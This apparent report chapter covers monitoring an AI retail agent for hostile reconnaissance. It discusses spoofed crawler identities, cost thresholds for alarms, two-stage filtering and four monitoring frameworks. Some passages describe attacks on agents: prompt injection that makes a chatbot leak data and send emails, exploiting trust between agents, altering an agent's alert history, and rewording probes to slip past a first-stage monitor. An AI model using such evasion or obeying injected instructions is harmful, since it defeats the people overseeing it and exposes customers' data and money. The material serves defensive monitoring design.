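Visitors sometimes state who they are, and the retailer can check some of these claims. A program that requests a web page normally includes its name in the request, and AI companies publish their crawlers' names so that website owners can let them in. Because anyone can copy these names, the companies also publish the network addresses their crawlers use, and an owner can check whether a request came from one of them.

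In August 2026, GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Are Posing as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek to Target Credentials* described a group of scanners that used the names of 13 AI crawlers. Visits under six of those names came from the same 824 addresses in almost equal numbers. *Threat actors are posing as AI crawlers to hunt for exposed credentials* (Markovic, 2026) reports that GreyNoise compared all 824 addresses with the published ranges of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Amazon and found no matches. During the same weeks, thousands of visits under the name of Anthropic's crawler came from Anthropic's real range, so the check could recognise genuine visits.

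The forged name matched the real one exactly, so a rule that checked only the name would have admitted the scanners. Blocking whole address ranges would have been impractical because the addresses were spread over 795 separate blocks of 256. The connection fingerprint was more useful because all six names arrived with the same one, which had also appeared with more than 1,500 other program names in the previous 90 days.

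The check shows that these visitors were not the crawlers they claimed to be, but it doesn't establish their purpose. A researcher or a price-comparison service might also use a crawler's name to get past a block. The files they requested were the evidence of hostile purpose, and included cloud access keys, private keys and configuration files where applications store passwords. GreyNoise isn't naming who was responsible and, according to Markovic, can't confirm whether any request returned a file.

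A genuine identity doesn't show why a request was sent either. When an agent sends a request through a scanning service, as in the Transluce case, the target would presumably see the service's real address, so an identity check would confirm the service but reveal nothing about the agent using it.

By checking crawler addresses, the retailer can expose scanners that look for the agent's configuration files under a known crawler's name. Most of the 1,500 names were those of ordinary browsers, which the retailer can't check this way because browsers have no published address list. In the chat window, the equivalent check is a login. If accounts are hard to create, a login makes it harder to probe from many of them, but it doesn't stop someone from probing with their own account or a stolen one.

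## Arranging monitors by class of risk

The retailer's agent answers questions about opening hours and pays out money. A prober who learns how it pays out money can cost the retailer far more than one who learns how it answers questions. A risk class is a group of agent functions or threats that could cause a similar kind and amount of harm. By sorting its agent's functions into these classes, the retailer can reserve its most expensive monitors, including its own staff, for conversations where a mistake would be costly, and use a cheap check for the rest.

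### When an alarm is worth investigating

Suppose a monitor flags a conversation that has probability p of being hostile probing. If an employee investigates and the conversation was harmless, the retailer loses F, which covers the employee's time and any trouble for the customer. If nobody investigates and the conversation was hostile, the retailer loses M, the harm that an investigation would have prevented. Investigating is worthwhile when the expected cost of ignoring the alarm is higher:

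p × M > (1 − p) × F

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > F / (F + M)

In an invented example, F is £50. If M is £5,000 for refunds, the threshold is 50/5,050, or about 1%. If M is £100 for public answers, the threshold is 50/150, or about 33%. An employee should therefore look at a suspicious refund conversation even if 98 out of 100 like it are harmless.

Under this rule, some detectors that looked useless when probing was rare are accurate enough for some uses. With a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, only about 4% of alarms were real, which is enough for refunds but much too low for public answers. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.1% raised the share of real alarms to 31%, still just short of the threshold for public answers.

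M is easy to overstate, because a prober who learns the £50 limit has not yet stolen any money. An estimate of M has to include the chance that an attack follows and the chance that an investigation would stop it. If the prober already has his answer, investigating helps only if the retailer then acts, for example by holding that account's claims. Better controls also reduce M. If a hard check in the refund tool cut M from £5,000 to £500, the threshold would rise to 9%, and staff could ignore many alarms they would otherwise have to read.

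F depends on the response. Asking a visitor to log in again might cost £1 in lost goodwill instead of £50 in staff time. With F at £1, the threshold for public answers falls from 33% to 1%, so the retailer can ask for a new login on weak evidence and reserve staff time for stronger evidence.

The rule doesn't account for how many investigations staff can manage. If M were £100,000, the threshold would be 0.05%, which is the share of all sessions that were probing in the earlier example, so staff would have to investigate every conversation. When there are too many alarms to handle, it makes sense to start with those where p × M is largest. A refund alarm with a 4% chance of being real has an expected loss of £200, while a public-answer alarm with an 80% chance has an expected loss of £80, so staff should open the refund alarm first even though it is probably false.

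### Filtering in two stages

A language model can read every conversation for signs of probing, but this is slow and expensive. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends applying simple fixed filters to all traffic and using a language model to analyse only the risky or ambiguous cases. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes a similar design in LogRAG, a system for analysing computer logs, in which one component flags unusual entries and a language model then reassesses them.

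The table applies two stages to the earlier example of 100,000 sessions, of which 50 are probing. The pass rates are invented.

| Point in the process | Harmless sessions | Probing sessions | Share that are probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 99,950 | 50 | 0.05% |
| After stage one, which passes 2% of harmless and 95% of probing sessions | about 2,000 | 47.5 on average | 2.3% |
| After stage two, which passes 5% of harmless and 90% of probing sessions | about 100 | about 43 | 30% |

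The language model reads about 2,050 sessions instead of 100,000. At 10,000 conversations a day, staff would receive about 14 alarms, four of which would be real.

After stage one, 2.3% of the remaining sessions are probing, which is above the 1% threshold for refunds. Staff should still run stage two before investigating, because the sessions it rejects include only about five probing sessions in 1,900, or 0.25%. If every session involved refunds, investigating the rejected ones would cost about £95,000 in false alarms and prevent about £24,000 in losses. For public answers, even the 30% reached after stage two is slightly below the 33% threshold, so staff should ignore those alarms unless they have other evidence.

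Requiring both stages to flag a session lowers the detection rate to 95% × 90%, or 85.5%. The retailer could instead run both monitors on all the traffic and raise an alarm when either one flags a session. That would catch nearly all 50 probing sessions but produce about 6,900 false alarms. Only 0.7% of the alarms would be real, which is too few even for refunds.

All these figures assume that the two stages err independently, which they may not. For example, both would probably flag a journalist who asks questions to compare shopping assistants. If stage two flagged 25% of the harmless sessions that reach it instead of 5%, there would be about 500 false alarms and only 8% of all alarms would be real. The language model's prompt can also create shared errors. *From Noise to Signal* cautions that putting keywords associated with anomalies in a model's prompt may influence how it classifies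 borderline logs. If the retailer tells the language model why stage one flagged a session, the model may flag it for the same reason.

### Four proposals for organising the monitors

The retailer also has to decide which records each monitor should read. Zhang and colleagues divide the work of an application like the retailer's agent into eight stages:

1. The shopper sends a message.
2. The agent's software asks the MCP servers which tools they offer.
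3. The software sends the model a prompt containing the message, and the model may also draw on documents and memory.
4. The model returns a draft reply or a plan for using tools.
5. The software runs the tools.
6. It puts the results into a final prompt.
7. The model writes its final reply.
8. The software delivers the reply to the shopper.

They then list 14 categories of threat, from prompt injection to misinformation, and describe which records would reveal each one and at which stages. The categories come from a technical reference under development in Singapore. Reconnaissance is not one of them, but several of the listed signs would also indicate it.

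| Possible trace of reconnaissance | Category it falls under | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| Very broad document searches | Sensitive data leakage | 3, 5 |
| Many similar messages, or use that repeatedly stops just short of a quota | Memorisation leakage | 1 |
| Queries that differ by a word or two and explore where the model's answers change | Model theft | 1, 8 |
| Slightly varied requests that measure response times | Model theft | 4, 5, 7 |
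| Reworded versions of a refused request, or a sudden change in what the user wants | Application misuse | 1, 3 |

If the retailer gave each category its own monitor, an attacker who did a little in each category might trigger none of them. The alarm thresholds could also be far too high to detect reconnaissance. Zhang and colleagues illustrate memorisation leakage with 10,000 slightly altered prompts to a customer support agent, and model theft with about 50,000 queries. Someone scouting the retailer's agent may need fewer than 30 messages, so they would not reach a threshold set for those larger attacks.

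One measure Zhang and colleagues use to find similar messages is edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one message into another. Changing a claim from £45 to £49 gives a distance of one. Like other comparisons of near-identical queries, edit distance does little to detect questions about tools. They compare messages within a single session, so an attacker who opens a new chat for each claim would avoid the check.

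Their schema does include watching who reads the logs and dashboards, where an intruder could study the agent without sending it a message. Monitors of the chat window would miss this kind of reconnaissance. Some of their other measures require the model's internal states, which a retailer that rents its model usually can't obtain. The work is a position paper and reports no experiments.

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, organise their work by layer instead of threat. They describe AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source program from a security laboratory at the Chinese company Tencent that tests AI systems for weaknesses. It matches a method to each of four layers:

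- For infrastructure such as model servers, it uses fixed rules, of which it has more than 1,400 for known vulnerabilities.
- For MCP servers and other tools, a language model reads the code and tool descriptions.
- For the agent's behaviour, a language model questions the agent over several turns.
- For the model itself, the program applies many jailbreak methods and another model judges the replies.

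The reason is that each layer needs a different kind of evidence. Yang and colleagues point out that no text-matching pattern can decide whether someone has jailbroken a model, and that reading source code can't generally prove that a server is open to strangers. The same should largely apply to live monitoring. A fixed rule is enough to detect a stranger contacting the retailer's model server, but recognising an attempt to map the refund process may require a language model. However, AI-Infra-Guard looks for weaknesses before an attacker does, and success at that wouldn't show that a live monitor built on the same layers can recognise a prober among customers.

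MAESTRO is a framework for threat modelling, which means working out in advance how someone could attack a system. It divides an agent and its surroundings into seven layers: foundation models, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment and infrastructure, evaluation and observability, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents. *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) applied MAESTRO to a prototype agent that monitors network traffic. In tests, one attack replayed traffic to overload the agent, and another altered the log history it used as memory. The attacks delayed the agent's updates and increased its computing load.

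Zambare and colleagues conclude that MAESTRO is workable for mapping threats in operation. Their tests are better evidence that the prototype was vulnerable than that the framework helps to detect anything, and neither attack they tested was reconnaissance. The mapping is also inconsistent, because the seven layers have names such as "data operations" but the table that assigns threats to layers uses others, such as "planning" and "reasoning". A retailer would therefore have to guess which records to monitor for each threat.

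*Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* is a short entry in a larger guide from RAND, an American research organisation. It takes its definition of agent monitoring from a software vendor, refers readers to two documents from the US standards agency NIST, and lists commercial products. The problems it names include a model's performance gradually declining and the difficulty of linking an agent's output to measures such as customer satisfaction. These concern service quality more than attacks. The entry specifies no log fields or alarm thresholds and doesn't mention reconnaissance.

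| Proposal | How it organises the work | What testing it has had |
|---|---|---|
| Schema by Zhang and colleagues | 14 threat categories, eight workflow stages | None |
| AI-Infra-Guard, by Yang and colleagues | Four layers, one method for each | Working software for finding weaknesses, not for live monitoring |
| MAESTRO, as Zambare and colleagues applied it | Seven layers | Two attacks on one prototype, neither of them reconnaissance |
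| Guidance from RAND | General advice and a list of products | None |

None of the four proposals measures how well an arrangement of monitors detects reconnaissance. They mainly concern where to look, and the layer or stage of an attack is a poor guide to how much harm it could do. The retailer's order lookup and refund tools both run at stage five, but a missed attack on refunds could be much more expensive than one on order lookup. The retailer can use the stages to choose which records to monitor and the risk classes to decide how much effort to spend on them.

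### Correlating records without reading messages

The first stage of a filter can use event logs instead of reading conversations. Many companies already have a security information and event management system (SIEM), which collects logs from different sources. *Context-Aware Web Attack Detection in Open-Source SIEM Systems* (2026) explains that the basic purpose of a SIEM is to infer from several events a situation that no single event reveals. A typical rule raises an alarm when events meet a set of conditions within a certain time. The retailer could have a rule that raises an alarm when several failed order lookups are followed within an hour by a refund claim from the same device.

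To find unapproved agents on company computers, *Detecting Shadow AI* proposes rules that look for a sequence of events, such as a program looking up the address of a language-model service and then starting a command shell. Operating-system records can show both events without any prompt text. Because the rules run continuously, they would also catch short-lived agents that a periodic scan would miss. But they require a company to collect and process a large volume of records, and the study does not evaluate them.

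Leong (2026) reported in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection* that sessions without data theft rarely retrieved a stored fact and then sent an email. But at the rates in Leong's separate study of retrieval observability, a stage-one rule based on that sequence would pass about 25,000 to 58,000 of the 100,000 sessions to the language model. The retailer would therefore have to count how often any sequence occurs in its own ordinary traffic before relying on it.

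Correlation without message text is suited to detecting reconnaissance that involves actions, but not reconnaissance through questions to the agent. To protect privacy, the retailer could still use it as the first stage for refunds and have the language model read messages only in flagged sessions. The retailer would then have to keep the text until the first stage finishes.

### Monitors for the retailer's agent

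The table below shows one possible arrangement. The values of M are invented, and the thresholds are based on a cost of £50 to investigate a false alarm.

| Risk class | Cost of a miss and threshold | Signal | Monitor | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public answers | £100, 33% | Repeated questions about tools, rules and refusals | Running total for each account | Give shorter answers about the agent and mark the account |
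| Order and customer data | £1,000, 5% | A run of lookups for nonexistent orders or other people's orders | Fixed rule on the lookup tool, then a language model | Ask for a new login and slow further lookups |
| Refunds | £5,000, 1% | Claims that differ only in amount, or requests for a tool's raw output | Comparison of claims by card and device, then a language model | Hold the claim until an employee approves it |
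| Model server, MCP servers and keys | £50,000, 0.1% | Contact from anything except the retailer's own software, or use of a decoy key | Fixed rule | Block the source and replace any exposed key |

Alerts from the fixed rule in the last row don't need a language model to confirm them, but a single scanner visit rarely leads to a £50,000 loss. The retailer can block such visits automatically and call an employee only if the visitor gets past the login or uses a decoy key.

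For the other classes, the first response is mild because most alarms will be false. An honest customer whose refund is held waits a little longer but still gets her money if the claim is valid. A mark on an account has no immediate effect, so the retailer can apply it on much weaker evidence than an investigation would require.

Nobody has tested this arrangement as a whole, and the evidence for its parts is uneven. Experiments support using decoy keys against automated attackers, and research on image classifiers supports comparing near-identical requests. A simulation of a web service supports using the running total, but there is hardly any evidence for using it against attacks as small as a few questions to a chatbot.

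### Reaching a high-risk function through a low-risk one

An attacker can learn about the refund tool without using it, by asking the public help function how refunds work. If the function's documents include the staff's refund procedure, its answer may reveal the £50 limit. A monitor that classed this conversation as public answers would use a threshold of 33%, even though the possible loss is closer to that for refunds.

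The retailer should therefore classify a conversation both by the function the visitor used and by what the visitor could learn from it. The refund procedure belongs in the refund class wherever it is stored. This requires labelling the documents, which the retailer would have to do anyway to decide which of them the agent may show to the public.

Marking accounts also helps. Suppose the detector with the 1% false positive rate flags someone's questions about tools. The chance that he is probing is then about 4%, which is too low to justify investigating a public-answer session. If he later files a refund claim from the same account, the threshold is only 1%, so his earlier questions are enough to hold the claim. However, at least one in every hundred honest customers would also be marked and wait longer for a refund. An attacker can avoid the mark by asking from one account and claiming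 from another, unless the retailer can link the two.

Splitting the agent into separate agents for each risk class may separate the classes only weakly. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a prompt injection could make a single support chatbot disclose internal data and then take unauthorised actions such as sending emails. Using several agents doesn't remove this danger if they trust each other. The paper cites a study in which every agent tested was vulnerable to attacks that exploit trust between agents. If the retailer's refund agent accepts whatever the chat agent sends, the refund agent needs at least as much monitoring as before the split.

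### Blind spots that monitors share

Adding monitors helps little if they all miss the same attacks. In the two-stage filter, stage two cannot catch what stage one rejects. If both stages also lack memory, as Azarafrooz argues typical guardrails do, improving the language model won't help detect a prober who asks one question per visit.

Monitors are more likely to make different mistakes when they read different records. A monitor that compares refund amounts can catch something that a language model reading the messages misses, and vice versa. But no combination of monitors can detect passive reconnaissance that leaves the retailer no record.

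An attacker who learns how the first stage works can try to evade it. Suppose rewording cuts the share of probing sessions that stage one passes to the language model from 95% to 40%. The filter then raises about 18 true alarms instead of 43, and the retailer cannot tell from the alarms that any are missing. To look for missed probing, the retailer could send the model a random 1% of the rejected sessions. Of these roughly 980 sessions, fewer than one would be probing on average, but the model would raise about 49 extra false alarms. Random checks are therefore a poor way to find what stage one misses when probing is this rare.

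Planted tests work better because the retailer knows which sessions should raise an alarm. Yang and colleagues describe an agent module in AI-Infra-Guard that questions a deployed agent through dialogue alone and has stopping rules that limit the cost. To test its live monitoring, the retailer could run this module from an unannounced account and count how many of the module's sessions pass each stage. This would measure detection only for the module's own methods, so a good result wouldn't rule out blind spots for other methods.

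Attackers can also target the monitor. The threats that Zambare and colleagues list include an attacker altering an agent's alert history so that the agent misses a repeated attack. Yang and colleagues designed their MCP auditor to treat everything it examines as untrusted, so that hidden instructions are less likely to control it. The retailer should design its monitor the same way and keep fixed rules, such as the one on decoy keys, outside the language model's control.

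### Keeping the number of alarms manageable

Every monitor adds false alarms. If the retailer gave each of the 14 threat categories its own monitor with a false positive rate of 0.1%, and no harmless conversation triggered more than one, staff would get about 140 false alarms a day. The two-stage filter produces about 10. Staff who see 140 false alarms a day will probably start dismissing real alarms, so another false alarm costs more than the £50 in the threshold rule.

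The retailer can reduce the load by combining all the alarms about one account into a single case. If an account triggers the monitors for reworded refusals, broad searches and refund amounts, an employee sees one case with three pieces of evidence instead of three weak alarms. Labeling each piece of evidence by strength also helps. AI-Infra-Guard labels its infrastructure findings as verified, based on a software version, or inferred. The retailer could similarly distinguish the use of a decoy key from a question that a language model rated as suspicious.

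In *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) note that many detection systems also give analysts little context, so analysts often start an investigation by comparing several logs by hand. They built a workflow in which a language model receives an overview of the available data, chooses from a set of prepared queries, extracts evidence from the results and gives a verdict. The model's verdicts were significantly more accurate with the workflow than without it.

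The workflow used records from Suricata, a program that detects attacks in network traffic, so the result doesn't show that the workflow would recognise a shopper probing an agent. It does suggest that the retailer should give its language model a fixed set of queries, such as ones that look up an account's earlier claims and the other accounts that share its card, instead of just asking it whether a conversation looks suspicious. Limiting the model to these queries also restricts what an attacker could make it do by hiding an instruction in a message.
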